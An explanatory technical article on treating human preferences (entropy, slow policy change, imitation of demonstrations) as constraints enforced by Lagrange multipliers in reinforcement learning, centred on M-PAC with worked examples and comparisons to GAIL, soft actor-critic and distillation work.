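# Human preferences as soft constraints on a policy: Lagrange multipliers in place of a single reward

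## Why not put every preference into one reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts, its surroundings respond, and it receives a numerical score, called the reward, for the result. Training makes behaviour that leads to higher rewards more likely. Engineers have used this method to train Go-playing programs, walking robots and language models.

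The task reward seldom covers everything the designer wants. The designer may also want the agent to act roughly as a human demonstrator would, keep some randomness in its choices, and change its behaviour slowly while it learns. One option is to add all these preferences into a single reward, each with a fixed weight. Another is to leave the task reward alone, set a limit on how far the agent may violate each additional preference, and let training adjust the weights until the agent stays within the limits. These adjustable weights are called Lagrange multipliers, a tool from mathematical optimisation. *Multi-Preference Actor Critic* (M-PAC; Durugkar, Hausknecht and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest account of this second design.

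### Policies, returns and gradients

A state s is the agent's situation, and an action a is something the agent can do in it. In a video game, the state might be the positions of the character and the nearest obstacles, and the actions might be walking and jumping. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. In current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training changes the network's parameters. After each action, the environment gives a reward r and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process.

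The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return of an agent that starts there and follows its policy. Whether an action was a good one depends on how it compares with that average, and the advantage measures the difference:

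A(s, a) = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the next state. Suppose a character is in a state with a value of 10. It jumps, collects a reward of 1 and lands in a state with a value of 12. With γ = 0.9, the advantage of the jump is 1 + 0.9 × 12 − 10 = 1.8, so jumping did better than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

Policy gradient methods turn advantages into changes of the policy. They move the network's parameters a small step in the direction that raises the expected return J:

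∇J = E[ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s) ]

E stands for the average over the states and actions that the agent meets. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make action a more probable in state s. A positive advantage pushes the parameters that way and a negative advantage pushes them back. (The formula as M-PAC prints it lacks the ∇ before the logarithm, evidently a slip, since without it the expression gives no direction at all.)

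Estimates of this gradient are noisy. A common remedy is to train an estimate of the value or the advantage alongside the policy (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). This is called an actor-critic method, where the policy is the actor and the estimate is the critic. M-PAC has one actor and several critics, one for each source of preference.

### Measuring randomness and resemblance

Two quantities from information theory recur in everything that follows. Entropy measures how random a policy's choice of action is:

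H(π) = − Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one policy π is from another policy ρ:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / ρ(a|s) )

Both sums run over the actions available in s. If a character can only walk or jump, an untrained agent that does each half the time has an entropy of 0.69 using natural logarithms, the maximum for two actions. A demonstrator who walks nine times out of ten has an entropy of 0.33, and a character that always walks has an entropy of 0.

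The divergence of the untrained agent from the demonstrator is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the agent walks eight times out of ten after training, the divergence falls to 0.04. It reaches zero only when the two policies agree exactly. A designer who allows a divergence of up to 0.05 would therefore accept the trained agent but not the untrained one. The divergence also depends on the order of the two policies, and is 0.37 when measured from the demonstrator to the untrained agent.

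### The trouble with fixed weights

Let d_k be the preference cost of preference k, a number that is zero when the agent satisfies the preference and grows with the violation. The usual practice subtracts every such cost from the task reward:

r′ = r − w₁ d₁ − w₂ d₂ − …

The designer chooses the weights w before training. This fixed-weight reward is simple, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use it. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) describes hand-set, fixed weights as common practice in fine-tuning large models. It cites a system that scores text for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and adds the four scores with a weight of 1 each.

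A single reward needs a weight for each preference, and these weights are hard to choose. The game company Ubisoft describes an agent that learned to cross a complex map but jumped unnecessarily and kept swinging its view around. The obvious fix is to penalize jumping, but the preference "do not jump needlessly" doesn't specify how large the penalty should be. The penalty has to be balanced against the reward for progress across the map, and designers have no intuition for how the two scales compare.

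The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for safe learning, gives a more everyday example: a self-driving car that earns a fare for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. Some invented figures show why the fine is hard to set. If the fare is 10 and a beginner completes three trips an hour with one collision, it earns 30 minus the fine. Any fine above 30 makes it more profitable to stay parked, and a parked car learns nothing about driving. Months later, the same car can drive carefully, with eight trips an hour and no collisions, or recklessly, with sixteen trips and two collisions. Careful driving earns 80 and reckless driving earns 160 minus two fines, so reckless driving is more profitable unless the fine is above 40. No single fine suits both the beginner and the expert, and the designer couldn't have calculated either threshold beforehand,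 because the numbers of trips and collisions become known only through training.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out that a designer cannot translate a desired level of safety into the correct penalty, and check it, before running the algorithm. An agent with too small a penalty is unsafe, and one with too severe a penalty may fail to learn anything. The designer has to fall back on trial and error, but every trial is a full training run, and each new preference multiplies the number of combinations to try. When Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) searched a grid of weights in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2 of 49 settings gave a good agent with two preferences, and none of 343 did with three.

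The right weight can change during training even for a preference as simple as randomness. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, gives the agent a bonus for entropy, the randomness of its action choices, and the weight on that bonus is called the temperature. Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change which policy is best in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it can when there is an entropy bonus. If two actions have rewards of 1 and 0 and the temperature is 1, the best policy picks the better action 73% of the time. With rewards of 10 and 0, it picks that action more than 99.99% of the time. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, observe that the size of the rewards an agent collects differs between tasks and grows as the agent improves, so a temperature that suits the start of training may not suit the end. Durugkar and colleagues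 expect the right weight on imitation to change too, since resembling a demonstrator may help a novice a great deal and matter less later.

Finding the right fixed weights is difficult whether or not the reward hypothesis is true. This well-known conjecture is that any goal can be expressed as maximising a single number. If it is true, a suitable reward exists even when the designer has not found it. But as Roy and colleagues note, the hypothesis does not guarantee that this reward has a simple form, or one that a person could write down.

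### A limit for each preference

The alternative is to state the acceptable amount of each violation and leave the weights to training. A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with one reward to maximise and a limit on each of one or more expected costs:

maximise J(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ l_k for every preference k

J(π) is the expected return, J_k(π) is the expected total of the preference cost d_k, summed in the same way as the reward, and l_k is the threshold, the largest total the designer will accept. A policy that meets every threshold is feasible, and the best policy is the feasible one with the highest return. For the car, the designer picks a tolerable collision rate, and training raises the penalty for collisions until the car stays within that rate. For the jumping character, Ubisoft suggests a limit of 10%, which allows the jumps the map requires. The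 next section explains how a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty.

Such a limit applies to an average. If the threshold permits one collision an hour, the expert car above gets the most reward by driving recklessly in half its hours and carefully in the other half, which averages twelve trips an hour instead of eight. For the same reason, the best policy in a constrained problem may have to randomise, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that does not. A designer who finds the reckless hours unacceptable needs a different sort of limit, and Ray and colleagues list some: a cap on the probability of a large total cost, a cap on the average over the worst outcomes, or a separate limit in every state.

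A more basic objection is that somebody still has to write the cost functions and choose the thresholds, and a mistake in either can produce a bad agent just as a mistake in the reward can. On this view, constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the costs and thresholds. Ray and colleagues answer that engineers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that prohibitions will carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. The objection still seems hard to answer when the cost function itself is wrong. But constraints do help when the designer can already measure the violation, because a person can judge what collision rate is tolerable but not how large a penalty the reward should assign to each collision.

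### Preferences about events and preferences about the policy

Collisions and needless jumps are events that someone could count from a recording of the agent, without knowing anything about the network that chose the actions. The cost of such a preference is a function of states and actions, d_k(s, a). The textbook definition of a constrained Markov decision process includes only costs of this kind.

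The cost of differing from a demonstrator depends on the probabilities of all the actions, including those the agent did not take. Two characters might both walk through the same ten states, one because it walks nine times out of ten and the other by luck, since it chooses evenly between its actions. Their recordings are identical, but the first policy matches the demonstrator of the earlier example and the second has a divergence of 0.51 from it. M-PAC therefore writes its costs as d_k(π, s, a), with the policy π as an argument. This borrows the form of a constrained Markov decision process but goes somewhat beyond the definition. The program can also compute a divergence from the action probabilities in every state it visits, whereas a collision may be rare and can be counted only when it happens.

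"Human preference" has a wide meaning in this work. In much of machine learning, the phrase suggests people rating a system's outputs or choosing between two of them. Durugkar and colleagues include demonstrations, but they also count the designer's rules of thumb that a policy should stay as random as it can while still collecting reward, and that it should not change drastically from one update to the next. These two rules involve no ratings, but they are human preferences because an engineer holds them, usually for the good reason that agents without them tend to settle too early on a mediocre policy or abruptly lose what they had learned.

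### From queues to M-PAC

The use of constraints comes from operations research. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) studies a single controller with several objectives. Its publisher, Routledge, gives short delays, low probabilities of loss and high throughput as examples. The controller minimises one cost subject to limits on the others. Altman reduced the finite version of the problem to a linear program and used a Lagrangian approach to derive its dual. One of his examples is controlling flow and service in a single-server queue, which doesn't involve human preferences about an agent's behaviour.

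Methods for encouraging randomness and caution developed separately. Maximum-entropy methods, which reward a policy for its entropy as well as its return, appeared in the 2000s in work on optimal control and on inferring goals from demonstrations. Trust-region methods, the best known of which dates from 2015, restrict the KL divergence between a policy and its successor to limit the damage any single update can do. By 2018, researchers had begun to combine both approaches with the older work on constraints. Haarnoja and colleagues replaced the fixed temperature of soft actor-critic with a minimum on average entropy, so the temperature became a multiplier adjusted during training. In 2019, M-PAC combined randomness, slow policy change, imitation of a reference policy and a reward inferred from demonstrations, each with its own threshold and multiplier.

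## How does a Lagrange multiplier turn a preference into a training signal?

M-PAC treats all its preferences with the same mathematics, which applies to any preference whose violation a program can compute. With d_k again the preference cost and l_k its threshold, the training problem is

maximise J(π) subject to E[ d_k(π, s, a) ] ≤ l_k for every preference k

The limit applies to the average cost per step, whereas the textbook problem limits a discounted total. (Durugkar and colleagues print the constraint with an average over starting states and an unweighted sum over actions, but the loss they train on averages over the agent's own experience.)

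Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to lower a single number, so it cannot by itself keep a second number below a limit. The Lagrangian addresses this by combining the return and the limits into one expression.

### The Lagrangian

Each limit receives a multiplier λ_k, which is never negative, and the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit counts against it at that rate:

L(π, λ) = − J(π) + Σ λ_k ( E[d_k] − l_k )

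The return has a minus sign because the policy is trained to minimize L. Since the multipliers are trained to maximize L, the goal of training is a saddle point.

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of L(π_θ, λ)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the policy network. This recovers the original problem for the following reason. If a policy exceeds one limit by 0.05, a multiplier of 10 adds 0.5 to L and a multiplier of 1,000 adds 50. The multiplier can grow without bound, so this policy can never be the minimum as long as some other policy is feasible. If a policy stays 0.05 below the limit, any positive multiplier makes L smaller, so the maximum is at λ_k = 0 and only −J(π) remains. The minimum is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return.

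The same reasoning gives a rule known as complementary slackness. At the saddle point

λ_k ( E[d_k] − l_k ) = 0 for every k

so either the policy sits exactly at the limit or the multiplier is zero. A preference with a slack limit drops out of L, and the policy trains as if the designer had never stated it. A fixed weight behaves differently, because it goes on pulling at a policy that already satisfies the preference.

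Training has to alternate between updating the policy and updating the multipliers, so it matters whether the order of the minimum and the maximum changes the result. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) describes the problem as a game between two players, one choosing the policy to lower L and the other choosing the multipliers to raise it. The order makes no difference if two conditions hold. Some policy must satisfy every limit with room to spare, which is Slater's condition, and the set of policies must be convex, so that any mixture of two policies is also available. The paper makes the set convex by letting the agent draw one policy at random from a collection and follow it throughout. The car that drives recklessly in half its hours and carefully in the rest uses a mixture of this kind. M-PAC uses the same method but trains one neural network and keeps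 no collection, so it has no guarantee that the order makes no difference.

### One training step

M-PAC does not solve the whole game in each round. It takes a small step for each player, with step sizes α and β:

θ ← θ − α ∇L

λ_k ← max( 0, λ_k + β ( E[d_k] − l_k ) )

The gradient ∇L is with respect to θ. The slope of L with respect to λ_k is simply the excess over the limit, which makes the multiplier's update very cheap. For costs that are divergences, one round of training looks like this:

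```
at the start of training:  λ_k = 0 for every preference k

in every round:
    run the policy for a batch of steps
    record the states, actions and rewards
    for each step:
        compute the advantage A(s, a)
        compute the cost d_k(π, s, a) for every k
    D_k  = average of d_k over the batch
    loss = average of [ −A(s, a) · log π(a|s) + Σ λ_k · d_k(π, s, a) ]
    θ    = θ − α · gradient of the loss, holding A and λ fixed
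    λ_k  = max(0, λ_k + β · (D_k − l_k))   for every k
    update the value estimate from the recorded rewards
```

The threshold l_k affects the policy only through the update to λ_k. It does not appear in the loss, because the term λ_k l_k is the same for every policy and so has no effect on the policy's gradient. In any single round, the policy gets the same signal as it would from a fixed-weight reward whose weights equal the current multipliers. Durugkar and colleagues note how similar the two formulas look.

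That line makes the multiplier a running total of past violations that can't go below zero. M-PAC uses β = 0.0001, so an excess of 0.1 that lasts for 1,000 updates raises the multiplier by 0.01. If the policy then stays 0.1 below the limit, the multiplier takes another 1,000 updates to come back down.

### A worked example with two actions

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. The reference policy picks the better action with probability 0.2, and the designer allows the agent's policy a KL divergence of at most 0.1 from the reference policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation from Suboptimal Experts* (2020) solves the general form of this problem for a robot that learns from imperfect demonstrations.

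Hold λ fixed and find the policy that maximises the average reward minus λ times the divergence. Increasing π(a) slightly raises the average reward by r(a) and raises the penalty by λ ( log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) + 1 ). At the optimum the difference between these must be the same for both actions, since otherwise moving some probability from one to the other would help. Solving for π gives

π(a) = π_ref(a) · exp( r(a)/λ ) / Z

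where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy is the reference policy with extra weight on rewarding actions, and a smaller λ means more extra weight. The only unknown left is λ.

| λ | Probability of the better action | KL divergence | Next change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.47 | rises |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.11 | rises slightly |
| 1.04 | 0.395 | 0.10 | none |
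| 2.00 | 0.29 | 0.02 | falls |

When the multiplier is about 1.04, the divergence equals the limit, and the agent picks the better action with probability 0.395, roughly twice as often as the reference policy does. The multiplier also measures how much reward the agent gains per unit of extra divergence allowed. Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would raise the best average reward from 0.395 to 0.405, a rate of about 1.04. If the designer allowed a divergence of 2, the limit would be slack and the multiplier would be zero, because even an agent that always picks the better action has a divergence of only log 5, or 1.61.

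One can also find λ without training a policy at all. Inserting the formula for π back into the Lagrangian, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, leaves a function of λ alone:

g(λ) = λ log Z + 0.1 λ

The slope of g is 0.1 minus the divergence, so g is lowest where the divergence equals the limit of 0.1. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) derives the same condition for a different problem, in which a KL limit restrains an imagined adversary. In the two-action example, g is 0.46 at λ = 0.5, 0.44 at λ = 2, and 0.395 at its lowest point. That lowest value equals the average reward of the constrained policy, as expected when swapping the minimum and maximum does not change the result.

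Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, use this shortcut for systems that choose among written responses. They maximise one group's reward, minus a fixed penalty for divergence, while guaranteeing a second group a minimum average reward. The best policy again has the exponential form, so they only need to find the multiplier on the second group's reward. But Z is a sum over every possible response, and they concede that being able to compute it is a substantial assumption when a language model can write anything. M-PAC avoids this sum by using gradient steps.

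### What happens when the rewards double

If the rewards are doubled to 2 and 0, the learned multiplier also doubles, to about 2.08. The exponential formula depends on the rewards only through r/λ, so the agent still picks the better action with probability 0.395. With a weight fixed at 1.04, that probability rises to about 0.63 and the divergence to about 0.44, more than four times the designer's limit.

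Before the rewards changed, the fixed weight and the limit gave the same policy. Le and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under Slater's condition, and when the limit binds, every positive weight has a matching limit with the same best policy, and every limit has a matching weight. The two designs differ when the rewards change, because one keeps the weight fixed and the other keeps the limit fixed.

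Earlier algorithms also limit the KL divergence instead of giving it a fixed weight. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) does this because the relative scale of the reward and the divergence is arbitrary. *SPO* (2024), a planning-based method, makes the same choice and describes the limit as less sensitive in practice to the scale of the rewards.

The scale of the rewards still affects how long the search for λ takes. A multiplier that starts at zero, as in M-PAC, must reach twice the value when the rewards double. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation from Suboptimal Experts* instead starts the multiplier at the typical spread of the estimated action values, which doubles along with the rewards. It also scales the multiplier's gradient by the multiplier's current value.

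### In what sense is the constraint soft?

The worked example shows that, at a saddle point, the policy cannot stray from the preferred policies beyond the limit, even when it would gain a great deal by doing so. With rewards of 1,000 and 0, the multiplier settles at about 1,040 and the agent still picks the better action with probability 0.395. Durugkar and colleagues write that the relaxation lets the policy stray when its value function indicates better returns, but at a saddle point this can be true only within the limit.

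The remark is true during training. While the multiplier is near zero, the limit barely affects the policy, which can move towards a divergence of 1.61. Even that exceeds the limit by only 1.51, so at M-PAC's step size the multiplier needs at least 6,900 updates to reach 1.04. Training may also end before the policy meets the limit. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested an algorithm with a similar limit and found that its multiplier kept rising throughout training. This implied that the policy almost never satisfied the limit, and they concluded that the algorithm was in effect applying a large penalty.

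A high enough return can also outweigh the limit when the multiplier is capped. Le and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers at a number B because gradient methods generally need bounded multipliers, and they note that an exact solution requires an infinite B. Once the multiplier reaches the cap, the limit becomes an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight. In the worked example, a cap of 0.5 would stop the multiplier at that value, and the agent would pick the better action with probability 0.65 at a divergence of 0.47.

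A weaker version of the remark holds even at the saddle point. The limit applies only to the average divergence, so an agent that visits two states equally often may diverge by 0.2 in one and not at all in the other. All states share one multiplier, so the agent will diverge most where the most reward is at stake.

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* and *SPO* use the word "soft" in almost the opposite way from M-PAC. They call a fixed-weight penalty soft and a threshold hard, although both methods can enforce the threshold through a multiplier. M-PAC's soft constraints would therefore be hard by their definitions.

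### Divergence in the loss or in the return

A policy affects its average divergence from a reference policy in two ways. Its action probabilities determine the divergence in each state, and its actions determine which states come next. The pseudocode above accounts only for the first effect, because it differentiates the divergence at the states in the batch and treats those states as given. Also subtracting the divergence from the reward accounts for the second, because each action's return and advantage then include the divergence that follows.

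A collision's cost contains no action probabilities to differentiate, so the only way to discourage collisions is to subtract the cost from the return and raise or lower the probability of the actions that led to that return. A divergence can also be penalized directly in the policy's loss. Wu and colleagues call this "policy regularization" when the divergence appears only in that loss, and a "value penalty" when the estimated values include it too.

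An invented example shows the difference. An agent with no task rewards comes to a fork where the reference policy goes left or right with equal probability. On the left, the agent can copy the reference policy perfectly. On the right, the reference policy responds to something the agent cannot see, so the agent's divergence from it is at least 1.

If training differentiates only the divergence at each state, the agent copies the reference policy at the fork, so it goes right half the time and its total divergence averages 0.5. If training also includes later divergence as a penalty in the return, the agent goes right only 27% of the time. This raises its divergence at the fork to 0.11 but lowers the average total to 0.38. The second policy therefore satisfies a limit of 0.4 on the total, but the first method never reaches a policy that does. Its multiplier would keep rising indefinitely,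 because a heavier weight on the divergence at the fork only holds the agent more firmly to an even split.

*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) derives this effect for distillation, in which a student language model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher model. Each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the text so far is the state. The paper proves that penalizing the divergence between the two models over the whole text is equivalent to matching a modified teacher, which gives exponentially more weight to tokens after which the two models' probabilities will match. At the fork, the modified teacher's odds are 1 to exp(−1), which correspond to probabilities of 73% and 27%.

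The paper calls this a "future agreement bias", a term that reflects a real disagreement about aims. A designer who wants the agent to choose as the demonstrator would at every junction has reason to prefer the direct method, since the other agent avoids places that the demonstrator visits freely. But M-PAC's constraint limits an average over the states that the policy itself visits, so lowering that average properly requires accounting for where actions lead. Discounting also matters. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that penalties for the divergence at each state add up to the divergence between entire trajectories when the discount factor is 1.

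### What is lost by differentiating directly

The direct method also has a mathematical defect. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Distilling Policy Distillation* that its updates are in general not the gradient of any function. Ordinary gradient descent works to reduce a function, but these updates have no such function to reduce, so nothing guarantees that they will converge. Without task rewards, they still converge in simple cases where the policy is a table of probabilities. With task rewards, they can cycle indefinitely, as they do in the paper's example of a small decision problem where the teacher can distinguish two states that look the same to the student.

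They fix this by adding an extra reward equal to minus the divergence at the next state, which restores a true gradient and makes the example converge. They suspect that practitioners seldom notice the problem because they lower the learning rate over time or stop early. The result is awkward for M-PAC because the saddle-point argument assumes that the policy's steps go downhill on L. Durugkar and colleagues don't discuss how the divergences enter the loss. Presumably they enter in the same way as the cost for a reward inferred from demonstrations, which already contains log π in the form that yields a policy gradient when differentiated directly.

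Most work on distilling language models also uses the direct method, according to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026). One reason is that the direct method is less noisy. It compares the two policies at one state at a time, whereas a penalty in the return credits each token with the sum of everything that happens to follow it. *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), which treats distillation as a constrained Markov decision process, keeps both parts of the gradient to avoid the instability that Czarnecki and colleagues found.

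Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, measured the difference by distilling a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one. Penalizing the divergence over the whole text reduced it faster than the best token-by-token version, and noise-reduction techniques widened the gap.

Tang and Munos also describe a programming mistake that is easy to make when following M-PAC's notation. A program can compute the divergence at a state exactly, by summing over all the actions, or estimate it from the one action the agent took, as log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ). The estimate is correct on average, but its derivative, ∇ log π(a|s), averages to zero because the probabilities must add up to 1. A penalty built this way adds noise to training without moving the policy towards the reference policy, so a multiplier would keep rising and only amplify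 the noise. Durugkar and colleagues introduce their imitation cost as this log-ratio, though they later define it as the full divergence, which is safe to differentiate.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the log-ratio in the loss and in the reward by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with fixed KL weights. Training was unstable in several runs with the log-ratio in the loss, but stable with it in the reward, where it gives the correct gradient for the whole text. The paper also tested a popular alternative, which puts a less noisy estimate in the loss. Compared with that alternative at a weight of 0.05, the log-ratio in the reward improved Qwen's scores by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, and Llama's by 16% and 4%.

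Placement alone cannot explain these gains, because the two versions differ in what they penalise as well as in whether they account for later tokens. In the loss, the less noisy estimate pulls each token towards the reference model according to the divergence in the opposite order, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Moving the same estimate into the reward made training collapse partly or completely at every weight tested, because its gradient there is wrong in a different way. The experiments support including the log-ratio as a penalty in the return, at least for models of this size with a fixed weight. Shah and colleagues did not test a multiplier that adjusts during training.

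## How is imitating a reference policy written as a constraint?

A demonstration records states and the action somebody took in each. It contains no probabilities or costs, so a program must turn it into a number that training can hold below a limit. In M-PAC, Durugkar and colleagues do this in two ways. They train a network to predict the demonstrator's actions and penalise the agent for diverging from it. They also train a classifier to recognise the demonstrator's behaviour and reward the agent for fooling it. Both costs have a threshold of 0.1, but that number has a clear meaning only for the divergence.

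### Divergence from a cloned policy

Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning. A network receives a recorded state, and training raises the probability it gives to the action the demonstrator took there. The finished network serves as the reference policy, and the preference cost is the agent's KL divergence from it:

d_ref(π, s) = KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s) )

Some of the states that the agent visits may lie far from anything in the demonstrations, and there the cloned policy can only guess.

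The order of the two policies in the KL divergence determines which differences are penalized most. KL(π ‖ π_ref) weights each action by how often the agent takes it, so the largest penalties fall on actions that the agent takes but the demonstrator almost never does. KL(π_ref ‖ π) uses the demonstrator's frequencies instead, so it most heavily penalizes an agent that has stopped taking actions the demonstrator takes. For example, a demonstrator who meets a tree might pass it on the left or the right with probability 0.495 each, and walk into it with probability 0.01. The table compares two agents with this demonstrator.

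| Agent | Left | Into the tree | Right | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always left | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Even split | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

M-PAC's order favours the agent that has settled on one side of the tree. The reverse order favours the agent that hits the tree a third of the time, because that agent still does everything the demonstrator did. The two orders differ less when the threshold is tight. At a threshold of 0.1, an agent may walk into the tree up to 8% of the time under M-PAC's order and up to 13% under the reverse.

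The reverse order has the practical advantage of needing no cloned policy. Apart from a constant, KL(π_ref ‖ π) is the average of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrator's actions, which a program can compute from the recordings. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, build their constraint this way, with an added entropy term, and adjust its multiplier during training. They tested it on a game in which the agent tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole. The reward depended only on reaching the hole quickly, but in the 40 demonstrated games the marble also avoided two forbidden zones. The constrained agent broke these unstated rules 0.087 times per game, against 1.99 times for an agent trained on the reward alone. Its average reward was lower, at −13.46 against −11.31.

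In another version of the game, some demonstrations passed a forbidden circle on one side and some on the other, and the constrained agent averaged only 0.025 violations. The reverse order should help here, since it penalises an agent for dropping either route. But the test games started from the same positions as the demonstrations, so these figures measure how well the agent learned familiar situations.

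M-PAC's order also has a weakness when the cloned policy's variance is too small. Robot policies often choose a continuous action, such as a force, from a bell curve around a mean. If two such policies have the same variance σ² and their means differ by δ, the divergence is δ²/(2σ²). A limit of 0.1 then allows the means to differ by 0.045 when the variance is 0.01, but by only 0.014 when the variance is 0.001. The same limit is about three times stricter in the second case, even though the demonstrator has not changed.

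*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tests this effect. The experiment fixes a cloned policy's mean actions, which earn 60% of the best possible performance, and changes only the variance, between 0.01 and 0.001. As the variance shrinks, the divergence and the gradients explode, training becomes unstable, and returns stagnate or collapse. A designer who uses M-PAC's cost therefore has to check the clone's variance as well as its accuracy.

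### Fooling a classifier

Cloning treats each recorded decision separately. A small error can take the clone to a state that the demonstrator never reached, where it makes larger errors. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), proposed a method that accounts for where an agent's actions lead by comparing its occupancy measure with the demonstrator's. An occupancy measure records how often a policy is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less.

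GAIL trains a classifier alongside the policy. Let D(s, a) be the classifier's estimate of the probability that state s and action a came from the demonstrator. Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round. Each round collects behaviour from the agent, trains the classifier for one step to distinguish it from the demonstrator's, and updates the policy one step towards states and actions with a high D. When the agent's occupancy measure equals the demonstrator's, the best classifier gives every pair a probability of one half.

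Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while cloning never passed 60%. But cloning needed fewer demonstrations on a simple reaching task. Ho and Ermon also used only part of each recording, and Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) note in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that cloning is competitive with GAIL when given complete recordings. They report that GAIL can learn from as few as 200 demonstrated steps but may need 25 million practice steps of its own.

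M-PAC turns the classifier's output into a reward, trains a value estimate for that reward, and computes an advantage, A_gail, in the usual way. The preference cost is

d_gail(π, s, a) = − log π(a|s) · A_gail(s, a)

This cost can be used as a training signal because its gradient is an ordinary policy gradient towards the imitation reward, but it isn't a distance, since it is negative whenever an action is worse than average.

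A single choice between two actions shows the consequences. Suppose the imitation reward is 1 for the demonstrator's action and 0 for the other, and the agent picks the demonstrator's action with probability p. The two advantages are 1 − p and −p, and the average cost is

p (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/p )

This cost is zero for an agent that flips a coin, falls to −0.20 for one that copies the demonstrator with probability p = 0.9, and returns to zero for one that always copies. A threshold of 0.1 accepts every agent with p above about 0.40, but it also accepts agents with p below 0.03, which almost never copy the demonstrator. Doubling the imitation reward doubles all these costs, so the threshold depends on the reward's arbitrary scale, a problem that limits were supposed to remove.

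The imitation reward has no natural zero either. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that one common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent gains by prolonging an episode, while another, log D, is never positive, so the agent gains by ending it early. In their example, the demonstrator takes two steps to a goal, while another agent steps back once and then repeats the route. With the first formula and a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns about 2.44 and the direct route 1.78, even though the classifier gives the backward step no reward. Using advantages doesn't remove the bias, because the value of the next state still includes the rewards from a longer episode. They instead learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, which GAIL implicitly sets to zero.

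In M-PAC's experiment with a swinging pendulum, the multiplier on the GAIL cost rose steadily and eventually exceeded the one on the cloning cost. Durugkar and colleagues attribute this to the advantages continuing to provide a signal. Under the update rule, a rising multiplier means that the average cost stayed above 0.1, but a GAIL cost above that threshold is little indication of how closely the agent resembled its demonstrator.

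Ho and Ermon show that the best classifier's score in GAIL equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is related to the KL divergence but is symmetric, and it is zero only when the two measures are identical. A limit on an estimate of it would therefore be easier to interpret than M-PAC's limit, although the estimate would be only as good as the classifier.

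### A floor under the likelihood of the demonstrations

Five years before M-PAC, Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014), in *Imitation Learning with Demonstrations and Shaping Rewards*, had used a multiplier to combine demonstrations with a reward, but with a different aim. Their algorithm, SHAIL, is meant to reproduce the teacher. It has no task reward, only a shaping reward that contains a few rules of thumb, such as a penalty for collisions. The demonstrations supply the constraint:

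maximise V_shape(π) subject to L(π) ≥ L* − 0.01 n

V_shape is the expected total of the shaping reward. L is the sum of log π(a|s) over the n demonstrated state-action pairs, and L* is the highest L that a supervised learner reaches when it ignores the shaping reward. The slack of 0.01 per pair lets the typical probability of a demonstrated action fall by about 1%, such as from 0.900 to 0.891. The supervised learner's own policy meets this floor, so the constraint can always be satisfied. Since a higher likelihood means a lower KL(π_ref ‖ π) on the recorded data, SHAIL in effect limits the KL divergence with its arguments in the opposite order from M-PAC's.

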